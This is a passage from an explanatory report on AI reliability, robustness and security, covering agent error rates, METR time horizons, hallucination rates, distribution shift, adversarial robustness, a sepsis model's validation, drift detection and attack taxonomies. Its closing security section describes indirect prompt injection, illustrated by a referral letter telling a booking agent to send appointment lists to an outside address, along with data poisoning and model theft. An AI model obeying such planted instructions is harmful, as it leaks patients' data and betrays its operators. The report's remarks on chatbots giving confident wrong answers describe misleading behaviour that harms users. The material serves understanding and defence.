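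This calculation assumes that steps are independent, meaning that the chance of a mistake at one step doesn't depend on the task or on what happened before. Mistakes may instead cluster in certain tasks. If the agent gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the other 99, its average accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes 99 per cent of its tasks rather than 37. One mistake can also make later ones more likely. An agent that keeps notes as it works may record something slightly wrong, or lose track of its files, which makes later steps harder. It will then complete fewer than 37 per cent of its tasks.

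Agents can also correct their mistakes, and did so for about half of the errors Duan and colleagues recorded. If an agent consistently corrected half of its mistakes, the 37 per cent would rise to about 61 per cent.

The assumption that mistakes are independent also matters when several agents check one another. If three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 97 per cent of the time. If all three fail on the same tasks, the majority will still be right only 90 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that language models often share training data and fail together, and they list how diverse such groups really are as an open question.

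### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it was about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November with tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon doubled every four months on the plot before this update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

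METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind the figures published before that update. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model six times on each. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

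A 50 per cent success rate is convenient for tracking progress, but few people would call a system reliable if it failed half the time. The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the success rate follows the usual logistic curve against the logarithm of task length, GPT-5's two figures would put its 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute.

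The same numbers also give a reason not to take today's failure rate on a given task as permanent. METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. The 99 per cent horizon of half a minute is about eight doublings short of the 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At one doubling every four months, a model would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of the longer length about 32 months after an earlier model succeeded half the time. This estimate extends a trend and a curve well beyond the data.

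The GPT-5 figures also bear on whether failures occur independently. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes. The measured value was 25 minutes, so success falls off faster on short tasks than constant risk predicts. This would be expected if some tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length. METR's breakdown is consistent with this explanation. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

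The estimates for later models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of difficult tasks, a shortage that the longer tasks in the November update address. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Newsroom America reports that it is still unclear how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

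### Confidence and guessing

Failures do less harm if the system warns users about them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then assessed the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80. It discriminates well if it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always answers "70" is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which results to check.

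An agent's consistency limits how good such warnings can be. The steady travel agent could in principle report no confidence on bookings with infants and full confidence on all others. The erratic agent fails at random, so the most accurate confidence it can report before any attempt is 90%.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the latest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were so uninformative that keeping only the highest-confidence results worked no better than keeping a random selection.

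A confident wrong answer can be expensive. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer whose relative had died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told the customer that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travel. The customer bought a full-fare ticket, Air Canada refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess at facts when they could decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is, in essence:

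Wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain Astra's high rate, because only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly on the same test.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first model answers 236 (59 per cent) incorrectly and declines 164, while the second answers 16 (4 per cent) incorrectly and declines 384. Their accuracy is identical, but a user can expect the first model's answers to be right 72 per cent of the time and the second's 97 per cent.

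The rate leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate but be useless. The rate also covers fewer questions the more a model gets right, so a model with a higher rate can make fewer false statements. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly and 59 per cent of the rest wrongly makes 59 false statements, while one that answers 500 correctly and only 20 per cent of the rest wrongly makes 100.

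How readily a model should guess depends on how harmful mistakes are, as does the hospital's cut-off. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). If one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good, that chance must exceed 90 per cent.

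### What designers intend

All these measures depend on someone being able to tell a success from a failure. Leslie's standard requires a system to behave exactly as its designers intended and anticipated. Even the hospital's model doesn't meet that standard, because nobody intends its mistakes.

Reliability is harder to define for a general-purpose model. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the engineering definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, a known range of requests and stated operating conditions, and that AI agents currently have none of these. An airline agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check, and people could disagree about whether it had failed. Its designers can't list in advance every web page, tool and instruction it will encounter.

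If designers have only one general intention, that the model should do what its user wants, the specification moves into each user's request. Those requests are often incomplete, which leaves "exactly" with little to refer to. Capable models also still fail to do what users want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user asked for. That is one reviewer's opinion, but it describes a kind of unreliability that a test with a fixed answer key would probably miss. Designers also do not always want consistency, since a brainstorming tool that produced identical ideas every time would be of little use.

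People can sometimes recognise a failure that nobody had specified. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results. Newsroom America reports that they found none of the designs useful. They didn't need a written definition of a useful test to decide this. But such judgements come after the work is done, depend on who is judging, and are slow to repeat the hundreds of times needed to estimate consistency.

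Under a more modest standard, designers name a task, set a minimum success rate, such as 95 per cent of runs, and list actions the system must never take. Rabanser and colleagues tried part of this on τ-bench by checking whether agents made unauthorised changes, got payments wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A language model, GPT-4o, did the checking, so the counts are only as good as its judgement. A standard like this could cover nearly the whole job of the hospital's model, but for a general-purpose agent it covers only the tasks and prohibitions that somebody thought to write down.

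## Robustness when conditions change

The hospital's diagnostic model correctly diagnosed 90 per cent of the 1,000 patients in its test. Next year's patients may be older, the illness may be rarer, and the laboratory may have new equipment. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance under changes like these.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

In everyday speech, a coffee machine can simply be robust. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that machine learning needs a more explicit notion, because a model is only ever robust in some respect and to some changes. On their account, a claim of robustness names a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, the range of changes covered (the domain), and how far the target may move (the tolerance). They write it as a condition:

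d(*T*, *T* | do(*M*) = *m*) ≤ α, for every *m* in *D*

*T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *D* the domain and α the tolerance, while d measures how far the target has moved. The "do" means that something sets *M* to the value *m*, since Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as causal. The claim is about what would happen if someone made the change, so it can be true even if nobody does.

For the hospital, such a claim might be that the model's recall, the share of ill patients it flags, stays within 5 percentage points of its test value on any of the laboratory's three blood analysers. Staff can test this by running the same samples through each machine. If the claim doesn't specify which performance stays stable, staff won't know whether to measure recall or precision, and either can fall sharply while the other stays stable. If it leaves out the range of changes, they can't tell whether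 a failure on a fourth analyser refutes it. Without a tolerance, reviewers could disagree about whether missing one extra patient is enough to reject the model, or whether it is still acceptable after missing half of the ill patients. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which proposes a similar scheme for practical testing, bases the tolerance on the risks of the use, so a clinical tool gets a narrower one.

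A model's performance can be stable but poor. For example, a model that calls everybody healthy has a recall of zero on every analyser. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by assuming that the model already performs well under its training conditions. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) instead requires a measure of poor performance, such as a radar's positioning error, to stay below a threshold under every condition in a stated set. The hospital would probably want a similar limit, such as a recall of at least 85 per cent on all three analysers.

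No one can sensibly demand unlimited robustness. The hospital might require that the model never change its verdict when a patient's readings change by less than some fixed amount. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that only a useless model could meet this requirement. Suppose the model flags an ill patient and clears a healthy one, and between them is a line of patients whose readings each differ from the last by less than the fixed amount. Because the model flags the first patient, it must also flag the second, and so on down the line to the healthy patient, whom it was supposed to clear.

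This version of the proof assumes that a line of realistic patients exists, but Hornischer also derives the result from more general principles without this assumption. Any model that separates the ill from the healthy has a boundary, and tiny changes will alter its diagnosis of the patients next to that boundary. Hornischer considers letting the safe margin vary from one input to the next but finds this too weak, and thinks a probabilistic requirement is a more promising start. For example, the hospital might require that 99 per cent of its patients keep the same diagnosis.

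### Kinds of distribution shift

Let *X* stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and *Y* for the correct output, ill or healthy. The joint probability of inputs and outputs can be split into factors in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*)

P(*Y* | *X*) is the chance that a patient with given results is ill. P(*X* | *Y*) is the distribution of results among ill patients, or among healthy ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses these factors to sort distribution shifts into the three main types in the literature.

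| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*X*), the mix of inputs | P(*Y* \| *X*) | A retirement home opens nearby, so patients are older, but a given set of results means what it did before |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | P(*Y*), the frequency of outcomes | P(*X* \| *Y*) | An epidemic ends, so illness is rarer but looks the same |
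| Concept drift | P(*Y* \| *X*) and P(*X* \| *Y*) | Sometimes P(*X*) | Doctors adopt a new definition of the illness |

Covariate shift causes errors because real models learn P(*Y* | *X*) poorly where they have few examples. It would be harmless to a model that had learned P(*Y* | *X*) correctly for every possible input. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists but could not grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

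If illness at the hospital falls from 10 per cent of patients to 1 per cent but looks the same, that is a prior probability shift. The model's accuracy stays at 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, drops from 50 per cent to about 8. The model is robust to this change if the target is accuracy but not if it is precision, and a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the drop in precision.

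An alarm is nine times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of illness by nine. At the old rate of illness, it raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, but at the new rate it raises them only from 1:99 to 1:11. An alarm therefore indicates a lower probability of illness than before, although the illness itself has not changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(*Y* | *X*) can change under prior probability shift too, which makes it easy to confuse with concept drift. Freiesleben and Grote's example of label shift is COVID-19, whose later variants caused less loss of smell, but a change in symptoms fits concept drift better.

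The new inputs alone are usually not enough to tell which type of change has occurred. Suppose the hospital knows only that the share of patients flagged has fallen from 18 per cent to 10.8. Either of two changes could explain this. If illness has become rarer but looks the same, the illness rate is now 1 per cent and 8 per cent of alarms are correct. If the mix of patients has changed but each verdict means what it used to, half of the flagged patients are ill, as before, along with about 1.2 per cent of the cleared ones, and the illness rate is about 6.5 per cent. To tell which change occurred, the hospital has to find out who is actually ill. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift using the data alone when the new data are unlabelled. Real changes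 may also mix the types, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism of methods that assume only one type is present.

### Average and worst case

Developers usually train a model to keep its average loss low. Loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and *E* denotes an average over cases:

Average loss = *E*[ L(*x*, *y*) ]

Worst-case loss allows a small change, δ, to each input. It takes the most damaging change in a permitted set, Δ, and then averages over cases:

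Worst-case loss = *E*[ max L(*x* + δ, *y*) ], with the maximum over every δ in Δ

A common choice for Δ is the set of all changes that move each reading by at most some amount ε. The formula comes from work on deliberate attackers, but the maximum covers every change in Δ, whether or not an attacker causes it.

The two losses can be very far apart. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, which we can picture as a medical diagnosis. Each patient has one strong sign that points to the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time, and many weak signs. Suppose there are 10,000 weak signs, each averaging 0.03 in ill patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but averaging them cancels out most of the random variation, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than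 99 per cent of the time.

If every weak sign shifts by 0.06 towards the wrong diagnosis, the classifier's accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Each shift is tiny compared with the sign's normal variation, but the shifts add up because they all point the same way. If their directions were random, they would mostly cancel out and the average would move by only about 0.0006, so ordinary noise almost never produces the worst case. A classifier that uses only the strong sign is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the shifts.

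Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict holds for every classifier in their example. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most *e*, its worst-case accuracy is at most 19*e*. At 99 per cent ordinary accuracy, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 19 per cent, and at 96 per cent it cannot exceed 76 per cent. The strong sign is wrong for 5 patients in 100, so a classifier can reach 99 per cent only by following the weak signs for most of those 5. But small changes to the weak signs can make a patient whose strong sign is right look exactly like one of them, and the classifier then wrongly follows the weak signs. The bound is 19*e* because patients whose strong sign is right are 19 times as common as those whose strong sign is wrong.

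### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The theorem shows that the conflict exists for some data, but not that it exists for photographs or medical records. Tsipras and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a program searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training example and trains the model on the altered version. This sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, but reduced accuracy when there were many. They acknowledge the objection that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly, but reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models exploit brittle patterns that people ignore.

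In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much accuracy 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024 lose on unaltered images. For nearly all of them, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one group of 98 robust models had to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. They averaged 53.4 per cent accuracy under attack and 87.5 per cent on unaltered images, where they trailed ordinary models by 7.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap was 8.5 points even though the permitted change was half as large. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, at 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact architecture matches. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

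These figures describe existing models, so they can't show that the loss is unavoidable. A recent proof suggests that it can be small in principle. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They compare the boundary most robust to changes of size ε with the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth. They call this distance "geometric accuracy". It differs from the share of correct answers, but the two are related. Cases near the accurate boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so a classifier loses little accuracy by getting them wrong.

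The newer proof doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Their strong sign takes only two values, which breaks the proof's conditions, and their permitted change is large enough to make one class look like the other. The proof also doesn't make accurate robust models easy to train. With finite data, the number of examples it requires grows roughly as (1/ε) raised to the power *Cd*, where *d* is the number of inputs and *C* lies between 1.5 and 3. With only ten readings per patient, an ε of 0.1 and a *C* of 2, that is roughly 10^20 patients.

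Larger models may be more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on image models fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. However, these attacks included random perturbations, masks and artistic renditions, which are closer to average-case tests than to a search for the worst case.

Even a good worst-case score has limits. Testers can't try every change in Δ, so they run many attacks and report the accuracy that remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a stronger attack may lower that figure, and that mathematical certificates are rigorous but often too cautious. The score also covers only changes within Δ, and Delseny and colleagues point out that somebody has to define "small" and choose how to measure it. A classifier that withstands changes of 8 brightness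 levels per pixel may still fail on a photograph taken at dusk.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis, a response to infection in which organs begin to fail, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warned staff which patients were at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a regression model with static coefficients, so the model gave each input the same weight at every hospital.

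Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, and guessing scores 0.5. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and obtained 0.63. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. Later, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and obtained a similar AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

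Part of the drop comes from a different definition of the task rather than from distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded warnings that came after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. A model that predicts when doctors will order antibiotics can score well under Epic's definition without giving doctors new information.

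The spread among the nine hospitals is harder to explain this way, since a single study compared them. Prior probability shift cannot explain it either. AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so it depends only on P(*X* | *Y*), which prior probability shift does not change. Yet the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12 per cent of patients at each, had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56. Their patients probably differed in other ways too, such as having more complicated conditions.

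Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, a clinical definition of sepsis, and tuning on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

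| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement is substantial, but all four systems had tuned the new version first, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs untuned. The result is therefore evidence for adapting a model to each hospital, rather than for a model that works well everywhere without adaptation. Even after tuning, the sites needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

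The figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no usable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Data collection began as soon as each site had installed the model, so the study provides little evidence of how performance holds up over the years. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

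### Language models under altered conditions

Language models are constantly given questions in new wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and gave the results to 34 models. The models' ranking changed little, but their scores fell significantly. A buyer could therefore use the benchmarks to choose between models, but would overestimate how well the chosen one handles customers' own phrasing. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on reworded science questions. They may have memorised some of the original wording, or the paraphrases may have been slightly less clear. The models in both studies are now old, and *RoParQ*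 (2025) found that larger models were generally more consistent across paraphrases, though gaps remained.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on longer tasks. It took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, in which agents operate various software applications. Each run altered one of four things the agent relied on: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. Each could be altered in three ways, by removing something useful, adding something irrelevant or substituting something false, which made 12 variants of every task. One language model designed the alterations and another checked that each task was still solvable. The agent could ask a simulated user for missing information.

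When the tasks were altered, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8 and 26.4 per cent. Scores on the unaltered tasks did not reliably predict the size of the loss. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best unaltered score, 88, but dropped to 47. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64 and fell to 54.1 and 36.4 respectively. Kimi-K3 lost the least, going from 40 to 39, which made it the most robust of the ten models by this measure, although it still scored below most of the others. On Toolathlon, however, it lost 28 per cent.

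The most harmful alteration varied by benchmark. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful, while on APEX-Agents several changes to the procedures were about equally harmful. With Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The misdescribed tool still ran without an error message, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had completed in unaltered form, and found that the model rarely questioned the altered information.

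The study shows that current agents can be fragile, but its averages don't predict how much performance users will lose, because nobody knows how often real requests and documents have these defects. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. This suggests that more capable models will also be more robust, though with only ten models the overall trend could be due to chance.

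### Detecting drift

Organisations can respond to change by watching for it, updating the model, letting the model decline to answer, or switching to something simpler. Each response works only for certain kinds of change.

Drift detection compares recent data with a reference sample from when the model was working well, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance. The most direct method is to check the model's answers. If the hospital confirms the diagnoses of 20 flagged patients, it should find that about ten are ill if conditions are unchanged, but only about two if illness has fallen to 1 per cent. Missed cases take longer to find, because even under the old conditions only one cleared patient in 82 was ill. This method works only if the correct answers become known soon enough to be useful. In fraud detection, for example, they often arrive late.

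Without correct answers, staff can compare only the inputs. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes two common approaches. One is to measure the distance between old and recent data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of patients below each temperature last year and this year. The other is to train a second classifier to tell old records from recent ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

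These tests can detect a harmful change only if it is visible in the inputs. If doctors redefine the illness overnight, patients' readings stay the same, so comparing them won't reveal that the model is now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark tests that confirm this limitation. Comparing inputs also raises false alarms, because many shifts do no harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that a shift should not trigger intervention if decisions remain as good as before.

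*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that tries to avoid such false alarms by tracking disagreement between models. If models that agree about familiar patients begin to disagree about new ones, some of them must be wrong. The method has been proven to detect deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. It can miss mistakes that all the models share, because these cause no disagreement.

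### Retraining and correction

The right remedy depends on the type of shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore recommends testing first whether the frequency of outcomes has changed, and looking for concept drift only if it has not. When only the frequency has changed, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. For example, if the share of patients with an illness falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the odds of illness fall from 1:9 to 1:99. Staff then divide the model's odds by 11, which lowers a predicted probability of 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. This correction gives the wrong probabilities if the signs of the illness have also changed.

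Concept drift requires new examples. A team collects recent cases, has experts label them, decides how much of the old data still applies, retrains the model, and tests it on held-out recent cases. This assumes that the coming months will resemble the months the data came from. If the illness changes faster than experts can label cases, the new model will be out of date by the time it is ready. Teams can also train for a change in advance. Freiesleben and Grote suggest altering the backgrounds of X-ray images if the model will be used on images from other scanners, and *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by training them in noisy environments. This approach requires the team to guess correctly what the change will be.

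Retraining can also go wrong when the model causes the change. If an alarm prompts early treatment and the patient never falls ill, the records show a flagged patient who stayed healthy. A model retrained on those records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. Freiesleben and Grote discuss this as performative prediction. Researchers have shown that repeated retraining can reach a stable state in which the model performs well and causes no further shift, but only under very demanding conditions.

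### Abstention and fallback

A model that abstains passes difficult cases to a person. The hospital sets a minimum confidence, the model estimates how likely its verdict is to be right, and a doctor examines every patient for whom that estimate is below the minimum. This works only if the model's confidence drops when conditions change, which it may not, because the confidence estimate comes from the same old data as the verdict. After illness falls to 1 per cent, an uncorrected model still gives a 50 per cent chance of illness where the true figure is 8 per cent. Freiesleben and Grote describe altered images of moles that a model classified as skin cancer with high confidence. For an agent, abstaining often means asking the user a question, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little reason to do when it didn't detect that anything was wrong. Abstention also requires doctors to have time for the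 extra patients, who may arrive all at once if a new analyser makes every reading look unfamiliar.

In a fallback, the model no longer makes the decision. *Safety and Robustness* describes monitors that observe a system's internal states and interactions while it runs, and mechanisms that move it to a safe state when something looks abnormal. At the hospital, a monitor might check whether readings are within the range of the training data. If too many fall outside it, the software switches from the model to a fixed checklist until engineers have found the cause.

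For this to work, the monitor has to detect the problem in time, and the checklist must not depend on whatever has failed. A faulty analyser would feed wrong data to both. The checklist must also be good enough to use. Wong and colleagues note that the newer sepsis model outperforms standard clinical scores, so each false alarm from the monitor would temporarily leave patients with worse predictions. Stopping the alerts also has risks. The hospitals in that study could not run both versions silently for a fair comparison, because they depended on the alerts for clinical care. Such a hospital can treat "no alerts" as a safe state only if its staff still check for sepsis without them.

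## Security and deliberate attack

The hospital's diagnostic model became less useful when patients aged, an epidemic ended or the laboratory replaced an analyser, but none of these changes was intended to cause errors. Security is protection against attackers, who deliberately look for changes that will make a system fail.

### What an attacker can reach

Writers on AI have mostly kept the 2004 taxonomy's division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an AI system secure if it maintains all three through mechanisms that "prevent unauthorized access and use".

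A trained model has more targets for an attacker than ordinary software does, because its behaviour depends on its parameters, its training data and, in a language model, the written instructions it receives while running. Suppose the hospital also has an agent that reads referral letters and books appointments.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nobody copies the diagnostic model's parameters | Nobody alters them | The model answers when a doctor needs it |
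| Training data | Nobody recovers patients' records | Nobody plants false diagnoses in the records | Engineers still have the records when they retrain |
| Instructions | Outsiders cannot read the agent's booking rules | Only the hospital can change the rules | The agent has its current rules whenever it starts work |

A model can reveal information about its training records even when the records themselves are locked away. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, mention attacks that reconstruct sensitive training examples from a model, and others that work out whether a particular example was in the training data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, the second kind of attack would reveal that a person had been diagnosed with cancer.

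*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines AI cybersecurity in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The broad sense adds features such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These features are included because staff who watch a system for odd behaviour will notice some attacks as well as some accidents, and a check for wrong labels is useful whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. But if security includes accuracy and robustness, it can hardly be a separate item on Leslie's list of four objectives. Leslie's account is close to the narrow sense.

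### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks, sorts them partly by whether the attacker violates availability, integrity or privacy. For models that generate text or images, it adds misuse, in which someone gets a model to do what its developers have forbidden. It leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker.

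Data poisoning, the corruption of training data that Leslie's guide warned about, appears under both availability and integrity. An attacker who corrupted thousands of the hospital's records at random could make the model useless, though staff would probably notice. Corrupting a few dozen records that share an unusual feature might make the model clear every patient with that feature while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

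Adversarial inputs require no access to the training data, since the attacker alters what the finished model receives. Vassilev and colleagues report that altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, and that people wearing glasses have caused misidentifications in high-security settings. *Safety and Robustness* describes other inputs that bring a system down by requiring too much computation.

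A thief can steal a model by copying the file that holds its parameters, or by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. With the second method, each question may look like ordinary use.

Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions. If a referral letter contains an instruction to send the week's appointment list to an outside address, the agent may send it. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never deals with the agent. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity and privacy, since hidden text can stall an agent, change what it does, or make it leak information.

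### Accident and malice

Writers usually distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks.

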